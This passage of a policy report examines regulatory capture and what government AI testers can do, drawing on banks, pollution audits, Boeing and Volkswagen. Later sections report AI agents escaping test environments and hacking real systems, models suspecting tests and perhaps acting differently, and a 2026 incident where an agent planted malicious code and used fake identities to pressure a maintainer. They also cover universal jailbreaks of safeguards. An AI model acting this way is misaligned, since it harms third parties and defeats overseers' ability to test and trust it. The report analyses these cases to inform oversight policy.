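American data show a similar bias. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the risk estimates of 15 large banks that had shares in the same loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates of default risk were on average 25% below the median for the same loan, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk, and across whole loan portfolios the gap between low-capital and high-capital banks was about one percentage point. The link was weaker for loans to publicly traded companies,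 which outsiders know more about. This method can show which banks are more optimistic than their peers, but not whose estimates are correct.

One remedy is a simpler rule. *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025) reviews the research since Basel II and favours measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets and ignores its risk models. Hakenes and Schnabel recommended the same remedy for capture by sophistication. But under a leverage ratio, a bank needs as much capital for a safe loan as for a risky one, so it has a reason to prefer the risky loan, which pays more interest.

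### A supervisor farther away

Another remedy is to change the supervisor. In November 2014 the European Central Bank took over supervision of about 130 large banks from national authorities, while smaller banks kept their national supervisors. The rules remained the same for both groups.

Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, used German data to compare loans to the same companies before and after the change. A loan's risk weight is the percentage of the loan that counts in calculating how much capital the bank needs. Under the national supervisor, large banks had reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than small banks did for the same borrower, although the large banks lost more on these loans. After the change, large banks' risk weights rose by about 7 percentage points relative to small banks', which removed most of the difference. Among large banks,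 the increase was greater where fewer of the supervisors came from the bank's own country.

The new supervisor was stricter but seems to have known less. Risk models became better at predicting which borrowers would default at banks that stayed with the national supervisor, while at banks that moved, the models became worse at predicting defaults on the safer loans. A distant supervisor may be harder for a bank to influence, but it may also miss things that a local one would notice.

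Stricter supervision also moved some of the risk to small banks, which took on more of the risky borrowers. The large banks cut their lending to the same companies by about 10% more than small banks did. If a government regulated only the largest AI developers, some dangerous work might similarly move to smaller ones.

### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on delegated oversight comes from a randomised experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for false reporting, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors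 were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this system for 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, who received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plants. In the second year, the most accurate auditors also earned more.

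The researchers made similar surprise checks at some of the other plants to compare reported and actual pollution under both systems. The table gives the share of readings for airborne particles that were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Surprise checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plants that chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

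Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but the surprise checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share to about 5%.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. Their skills were the same under both, so the improvement came from better incentives rather than better training.

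Plants under the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The plants had good reason to worry about an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. Better audits might have achieved much less under a regulator that rarely punished anyone.

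Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes support one another. Without the surprise checks, a plant could pay the auditor on the side for a good report. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would keep getting work. Lawmakers who require outside audits of AI will also have to decide who chooses the auditor, who pays and who checks the result.

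### Officials who later work for industry

In Laffont and Tirole's model of capture, the prospect of a job can persuade an official to go easy on a firm. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) tested this in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, using about a million American patent applications. Many patent examiners leave the government for law firms that file inventors' applications and can pay much more. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialist group, so examiners cannot pick the strongest applications from a firm they like.

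Patent examiners who later joined a law firm granted that firm 12.6% to 17.6% more patents than they granted other firms. They also granted more patents to other firms near their future employer, where they might have hoped to work. The effect was stronger in years when firms were hiring. The patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from other inventors, which suggests that the examiners were approving weaker applications.

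The prospect of a job in industry can also make officials stricter. *Revolving Door and SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) covers, according to its abstract, 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, and 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Overall, the results fit the idea that lawyers who want industry jobs enforce the law more aggressively to show off their skill, though there was also some evidence of favours to prospective employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that earlier studies of American bank examiners tended not to find capture either.

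The difference may come from what future employers value and can observe. A law firm that defends companies wants people who are good in court, and a government lawyer can show this by winning difficult cases. A patent examiner who rejects a weak application impresses few people and annoys the firm that filed it.

An AI tester who finds a serious flaw in a model may likewise become more attractive to developers, who need people with that skill. An official who decides whether a particular developer may release its model is more like the patent examiner. This official may also have only a handful of likely employers in the field, because so few companies train frontier models. But a ban on later industry jobs could make it harder to recruit specialists, and Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results do not by themselves justify one.

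### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies heavily on aircraft makers to certify their own designs. Boeing, for example, pays selected employees to check its designs on the agency's behalf. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all this work itself. By October 2018, with this delegation in place, American passenger airlines had gone more than nine years without a fatal crash.

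That month a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people. Both planes had a new system called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

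Boeing originally designed MCAS to move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised this to 2.5 degrees so that the system would work at low speeds, but did not fully update the documents it had given the FAA. An international panel of aviation regulators found in 2019 that information about MCAS had reached separate groups at the agency in fragments, which made it hard for anyone to recognise how important the system was. The FAA had engineers who could have understood MCAS, but they did not have a complete description of it.

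The Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf were supposed to prevent this. A US House committee reported in 2020 that some of them had known about a simulator test and had not told the agency. In the test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

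Boeing also had a financial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required Southwest's pilots to train in a simulator. In a $2.5 billion settlement with the Justice Department in 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its own pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. A jury acquitted one of them in 2022.

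Lack of information only partly explains the FAA's decisions about the MAX. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if the problem wasn't fixed. The agency warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about three months after the analysis. Congress later required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over which of their employees may act on its behalf.

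### Volkswagen and the test its cars could recognise

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the closest precedent for an AI model that behaves differently when tested. Regulators measured exhaust fumes in a laboratory, where a car ran on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected these tests from signals such as speed, steering wheel position and air pressure, and turned the pollution controls up fully. On the road it turned them down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

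A small team at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired the team for less than $100,000 to measure the emissions of three diesel cars in ordinary driving. The researchers put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove one from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen had exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, though both had passed the laboratory test. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

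The team did not need access to Volkswagen's software. It had hoped to show that diesel cars could be clean, and had not set out to catch a cheat. But it did have unusual expertise, as the university had developed portable equipment of this kind after makers of truck engines settled similar charges with the American government in 1998.

Volkswagen responded to the measurements with more than a year of technical explanations and a recall that did little to fix the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, only after regulators in California and Washington had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. The refusal made delay expensive for the company, as it is for makers of new drugs.

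European officials had less excuse for missing the problem, because the EU's own research centre had reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. National authorities did not investigate why. After the scandal, American regulators said they would add tests without telling manufacturers what they were. From 2017, the EU required new types of car to pass an emissions test on the road.

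### What carries over to AI

Expertise was necessary in these cases, but it was often already available. The Gujarat auditors knew how to measure pollution, and the FAA had engineers who could have understood MCAS. Reports became more reliable when the checker did not depend on the firm, and when the firm could not prepare for the check. An AI regulator could adopt both practices without first knowing as much about the models as their developers do.

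The findings about banks and auditors apply most directly to developers, who also choose which results to publish and may pay the people who check them. A developer that runs five reasonable safety evaluations and reports the most reassuring one will understate risk, just as a bank does when it submits the lowest of five estimates. A regulator can reduce this bias by choosing the evaluation in advance or requiring the developer to report every result. It would have trouble measuring the remaining bias, because developers have no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the yearly defaults that banks can check their estimates against.

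Regulators would also need to adapt surprise checks. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified reports on 15 plants, and each report had a one in five chance of a second check, there was about a 96% chance that at least one would be checked. If a developer releases only three important models a year, the same rate gives a 49% chance that at least one will be checked. With so few models, a regulator can and should check every one.

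A second auditor helps only if it can get a different answer from the first. In Gujarat, pollution did not depend on who measured it, but an AI model that recognises tests could mislead dependent and independent auditors alike. Their agreement would then prove very little. Making auditors independent removes their reason to hide bad results but doesn't help them get accurate ones.

Road testing addresses that problem more directly, and the nearest equivalent for AI is examining a model's behavior in ordinary use. A regulator could have independent staff review a random sample of a model's real work while protecting customers' privacy. But Volkswagen's software relied on a few signals that any normal drive would change, while a language model might respond to subtle clues in almost any text. Pollution also shows up on every drive, whereas a model might do something dangerous only once in millions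 of tasks, or only when it has an unusual opportunity.

These cases also differ from AI because people inside the companies knew the truth. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software used to cheat, and people at Boeing knew that MCAS had become more powerful. Investigators could look for emails and witnesses, and the threat of punishment gave the companies a reason to be honest. An AI model may learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, so there may be no guilty engineer or revealing email to find.

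Even then, a developer's conduct can show what it believes, as the German banks' interest rates did. If a developer tells a regulator that a model is safe to run unsupervised, but won't let it run that way on the company's own sensitive systems, the regulator has good reason to ask why. The developer may be cautious or wrong about its own model, but it has more to lose from a mistake on its own systems than from an optimistic report.

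The West Virginia team could test Volkswagen's cars without the company's permission because the cars were on sale to the public. Outside researchers can test public AI models in much the same way, but they cannot test unreleased models, including those that developers use only internally. A testing body can examine those models only if their developers agree or are legally required to give it access.

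## What government AI testers and regulators have been able to do

Governments began testing frontier models in 2023 and have needed the developers' permission for most of the time since. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the most active testing body, still has no legal right to examine a model. The European Union gained that right in August 2026, while American states have mostly required only reports. Even so, government testers have found serious weaknesses that developers then fixed. They have also lost control of one of their own tests, and find it increasingly hard to tell whether a model that behaves well in a test would do so elsewhere.

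### Budgets, staff and independence

In June 2023, Britain's technology department had one AI researcher. Less than a year later, AISI reported having more than 30 technical researchers, and its research directors included Geoffrey Irving, a co-inventor of AI debate. It now has more than 100 technical staff. A government can evidently narrow its expertise gap within a year or two if it prioritizes this.

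The US centre has had more trouble. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent agency has filled in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its test results, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

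The EU's AI Office opened in 2024 as part of the European Commission and is the only regulator of the three. It had more than 125 staff by 2025, but many work on law, policy or promoting AI.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Small, with recent departures and no permanent head | More than 125 in 2025, in all roles |
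| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal right, though lawyers dispute how far it covers research |
| Power to fine or stop a release | None | None | Both |
| Answers to | The technology department | The Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | The Commission |

Developers spend far more than government testers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned up to $205 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). At that rate it would spend CAISI's yearly budget in about 26 minutes and AISI's in under three and a half hours. Most of the money goes on data centres, and testing a model costs far less than building one, so a testing body doesn't need a comparable budget.

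A small budget can distort test results. AISI found in 2026 that AI agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, and that the usual limits therefore affect how capable a model appears. A testing body that can't afford as much computing power as a determined attacker may underestimate a model's abilities.

Pay is a problem for all three bodies. AISI has advertised research jobs paying £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service. Most American federal specialists cannot earn more than about $200,000. Anthropic has advertised research jobs at more than $300,000, excluding any company shares. Some people accept less money to work on public safety, but a government that relies on this will find it hard to keep them for long.

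All three bodies also belong to governments that want their AI industries to grow, much as the US Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power while regulating it. CAISI is the least protected from politics. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, says the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. ABC News reports that critics fear the White House could change or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money and influence. Outsiders cannot tell who is right while the results stay secret.

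AISI depends on developers to give it access voluntarily, which could also make it cautious about criticizing them. Even so, in September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It may have chosen not to publish other results.

### What the laws let a government demand

The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale in Europe, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf.

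The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such a risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the AI Office must judge whether they have done enough. That requires assessing the model itself, which few people outside the industry are equipped to do.

The American state laws ask for less:

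| Law | What large developers must provide | Who judges it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days and confidential summaries of risks from internal use | The state's emergency services office receives the reports, and the attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Registration, a published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | A new state office |
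| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | State officials and outside auditors |

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes the thinking behind California's law. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better laws. The study presents this approach as a way out of the "evidence dilemma" about when to regulate.

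SB 53 makes the official's job easier by requiring a developer to follow its own published framework. An official can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without knowing whether they were the right tests. But the company writes the framework, and a vague commitment such as "appropriate testing" is hard to break. If the framework names a test and the score at which the company will hold a model back, anyone with the results can check whether it complied. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in these frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

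The penalties would barely affect a company with billions in revenue. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation, and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). However, a lawsuit over a broken safety promise could drive away the company's customers and investors.

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). As with the pollution audits in Gujarat, much will depend on who chooses, pays and checks the auditors. Auditors will also need people who understand frontier models, and most such people have ties to a developer or a regulator. For example, one author of the Carnegie study has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California office that receives developers'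 reports.

Companies still give CAISI access to their models voluntarily. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Trump administration had scrapped earlier AI security reviews as too burdensome, but began to reconsider after Anthropic said its Claude Mythos model was too good at finding software flaws to be released publicly. The administration arranged voluntary testing and considered compulsory reviews of all new models. In September 2026, President Trump instead asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. ABC News reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor whether they comply.

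### The Commission's first major case

The EU may soon use its new powers against Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of both as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report published on December 4. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems.

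These facts are hard to gather, even for the developer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, seven months after it happened, while collecting transcripts to give to METR.

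Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person reading one a minute would need about 85 working years to read them all. An investigator who wants to confirm there was no fifth incident will therefore have to trust Claude's review of Claude, repeat the search with a different AI system, or check a sample by hand. A sample would probably miss something this rare. If the 9.2 million transcripts contained ten incidents, reading 10,000 at random would give about a 1% chance of finding any.

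The law may be a bigger obstacle than the evidence. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) says that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. The exemption applies to research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not to testing "in real world conditions". The companies could argue that they meant to run a simulation, and the Commission could reply that the agents attacked real computers. If the companies win that argument, Europe's regulator will have little power over models before release, when their developers understand them least.

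### What the tests found and what developers fixed

AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after two years of testing. At the start of 2024, the models it tested completed just over 10% of hacking tasks suited to an apprentice. By late 2025, models completed half, and one had completed tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. On difficult open-ended questions about biology, people with doctorates scored 38% and the best models scored roughly 61%.

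AISI also ran controlled trials, much as the FDA requires for drugs, because a high test score does not show that a model helps anyone do something dangerous. In one trial, people without a scientific background tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who could use frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions of those who had only the internet (95% range 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean about 54% of the AI group did. The trial measured only written instructions, and following them in a laboratory takes practical skills that a novice may lack.

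These results went out of date quickly. The trends report estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, AISI reported that it was doubling every few months and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. The difference matters for planning because, over two years, task length would grow about eightfold if it doubled every eight months but 64-fold if it doubled every four.

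AISI's testers also try to defeat the safeguards that stop models from answering dangerous requests, and they have found a way past them in every system they tested. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on almost any forbidden request, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

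The figure compares only two models on certain kinds of request, and the trends report found that protection varied widely between models. The figure also measures only the effort of human experts. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so an attacker with the right software might not need those hours of expert work.

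Government testing led directly to some improvements. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer for its customers. Combined with another weakness, the flaws could have let an attacker take over a customer's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It also said that AISI had sent more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said that one universal jailbreak found by government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that jailbreak.

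These reports come from the developers, who have a reason to advertise successful cooperation. But the fixes are specific, and the testers were able to check them. The fixes also show that a testing body with no legal power can change a product when its findings are clear and the developer wants the same thing, such as preventing strangers from hijacking customers' accounts. A finding that called for a six-month delay would be a much harder test of the arrangement.

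Developers usually know more than government testers, but the testers can also know things that developers don't. AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed testers are uniquely able to use national security expertise in their evaluations, such as knowledge of which steps in making a weapon are hardest. Without that expertise, developers might test for the wrong danger.

### When a model suspects a test

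Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model may say that it suspects a test, or researchers may find the suspicion only by examining the model's internal activity (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The suspicion misleads testers only if it changes the model's behavior.

Test environments can reveal a surprising amount to the AI being tested. In April 2026, AISI described a test in which it put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment on its research platform and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of the human operators was and reconstructed part of the history of AISI's research.

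AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 was 43%, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic counted only transcripts in which suspicion seemed to influence a choice the model made. That is closer to what a regulator needs to know. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed, or whether they changed for the better.

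In the worst case, a tester would need far more tests. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it never suspected a test, about 300 tests would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it suspected 96% of tests, the tester would need about 7,500 for the same chance. Running that many is practical for a short automated test, but probably not for one in which an agent works for days. If the model suspected every test, no number of tests would reveal the misbehavior.

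A tester can look for this problem by giving a model pairs of similar tasks, one realistic and one obviously artificial, and comparing its behaviour. But the model may recognise the realistic task as a test too. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) reports that the 25 experts interviewed for it disagreed about whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving provide any meaningful evidence.

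Testers can also watch what agents do in real use, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

### The July 2026 incident

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), testers had given AI agents a hacking challenge and run it 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later.

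The agents were supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, as a real attacker would have, and had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 was involved in nine of the 10 runs with unauthorised actions, which was 21% of its 43 runs. The rate across all other runs was about 1%.

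In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, which could have spread it to everyone who used the software. It created fake identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project. A human maintainer spotted the code and refused it, according to an AISI statement quoted in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026). The same agent sent people files and messages to persuade them to run malicious code. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and that some agents found the messages and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

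Several of AISI's choices contributed to the incident. It had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The challenge was also nearly impossible, which may have led persistent agents to try stranger methods. AISI had some warning, since a week before it detected the incident it had reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

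It is less clear what the model believed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the challenge in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) adds that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

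Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count an attack as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since the software project's maintainer would have suffered the same harm whatever the model believed. A model that suspects tests too often can also be dangerous, because it may attack real people while believing nobody is there. Newer Claude models attacked less in the recreated challenge, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

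AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests in response. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes the changes AISI then made with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Testers now have to justify internet access, monitors watch each test as it runs, and test designers have to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. AISI resumed most of its testing around October 1, about two months after the pause began. If METR is right that the length of task frontier models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grew by almost half in those two months.

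Even when these changes work, they make tests less realistic. Real attackers have the internet, so a test without it may underestimate how much a model could help them. A closed environment also looks less like the real world, which gives a model more evidence that it is being tested. Testers therefore have to choose between a realistic test that could hurt someone and a safe one that may give misleading results. Nuclear and drug regulators face milder versions of this choice, without the risk that what they are testing will try to escape.

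### Judging a new attack on encryption

Public experts did better with a problem that looked at least as hard. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results about lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had found. Governments and companies are adopting this kind of encryption because they expect quantum computers to break older kinds. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) reports that one paper described a new attack and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems.

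A lattice is a regular pattern of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper, but in hundreds of dimensions. How hard it is to find the lattice point nearest to a given spot depends on how the pattern is described. In lattice encryption, the recipient has a description that makes this easy, while everyone else has one that makes it extremely hard. Many practical systems use lattices with extra structure, which makes the keys smaller but might also help an attacker.

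The new attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so the work grows much more slowly than if it doubled with each increase in size. For a problem of size 1,024, doubling would take about 10³⁰⁸ operations, while a typical quasi-polynomial formula, *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*, gives about 10³⁰. That is a major theoretical advance, but a computer performing a billion billion operations a second would still need about 40,000 years. The practical danger depends on the exact formula and on which problems the attack can solve.

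The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main US standards for exchanging keys and signing documents. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which wrote those standards, took three days to assess the results and announced on December 3 that it remained confident in the standards.

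Part of the reason is that computers had already checked the proofs in Lean. When the cryptographer Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum attack on a central lattice problem in April 2024, other specialists had to search the paper for mistakes and took eight days to find a fatal one. In 2026 the panel could start by asking what the theorems meant for real systems.

It also helped that each standard specifies exactly which lattice problem it relies on and how large the numbers are, so an expert can work out whether an attack applies. NIST had spent eight years choosing the standards through a public competition in which cryptographers around the world tried to break one another's designs. By the time Claude produced its results, the government had its own specialists and knew whom else to ask.

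NIST is also CAISI's parent agency. It could judge a superhuman result in cryptography within days while its AI testing centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing. This fits Fukuyama's argument that capacity varies within a state, and it suggests that an agency's preparation can matter more than the capability of the system it is judging.

The case is limited as evidence. NIST was assessing its own standards, which gave it a reason to find them sound, although the outside panel reached the same conclusion. Anthropic also chose to publish the results with their proofs. In the same week, US officials urged a faster switch to the new encryption because of separate, unpublished discoveries about the cryptography in use today. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026) reports that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but outsiders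 have no proof to check and have to take the officials' word for it.

Most decisions about AI models also lack the features that made this one manageable. A regulator deciding whether Mythos 5.2 is safe to release has no theorem or exact standard to rely on, and its tests have not been through eight years of public attempts to break them. A government could create some of these features, for example by publishing specific limits on what a model may do and paying outsiders to show that a model exceeds them.

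### Three years of mostly voluntary access

This record is better evidence of what a testing body can find when developers cooperate than of what happens when they don't. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet given AISI that access. AISI could ask for it but had no power to require it. Cooperation later improved, and in November and December 2024 AISI published accounts of two joint tests with its American counterpart, which examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

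Voluntary access may also bias the results. A developer that expects a bad result can offer less time or an earlier version of the model, or refuse the test. If careful developers are more willing to cooperate, the tested models will on average be safer than untested ones. Models with public weights are an exception, because anyone can test them. AISI and the US centre tested one of these, the Chinese model Kimi K3, in July 2026 and found it worse at hacking than the leading American models.

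The absence of a disaster is weak evidence that any of this has worked. If each of 30 tested models had a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of them did. Even a good outcome could not be credited to the testers, because there is no similar group of untested models for comparison.

Compulsory powers would fill some of these gaps, but they could also make developers less open with testers. Companies that share a weakness with AISI today get free help in fixing it. If the same information could lead to a fine of 3% of their turnover, their lawyers may want to decide what the testers see. One way to limit this is to keep the testing body separate from the regulator, as Britain has done so far by not creating an AI regulator. Another is to punish concealment much more heavily than the weakness itself. The Commission's case against Anthropic and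 OpenAI may give the first indication of how compulsory powers affect disclosure, since both companies reported their agents' break-ins themselves and other developers will notice how Europe treats them.

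## Interviews, document studies and surveys on industry influence and public trust

Developers also try to shape the laws that determine what a government can demand of them. Interviews and documents can show how they do this, but it is much harder to prove that a law would have been different without their efforts.

### Seventeen interviews in early 2024

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the subject, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. The interviewees included a congressional staffer, academics and think-tank researchers. The study excluded people who worked for companies that develop general-purpose models.

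Wei and colleagues speak of capture only when industry influence leads to a policy that harms the public interest. By this definition, a bad law that no company asked for is not capture, and neither is a good law that companies helped to write. The interviewees most often named these channels of influence:

| Channel | Interviews | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would cost the country its AI race with China |
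| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for research, or supplying computing power that universities lack |
| Information management | 9 | Publicising good uses of AI while withholding details of how a model was trained |

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. One of the three thought this hardly mattered in an industry where training a model could cost a billion dollars.

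A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics. That resembles capture by sophistication, in which officials give way to arguments they can't follow. But only one interviewee described companies overwhelming officials with information.

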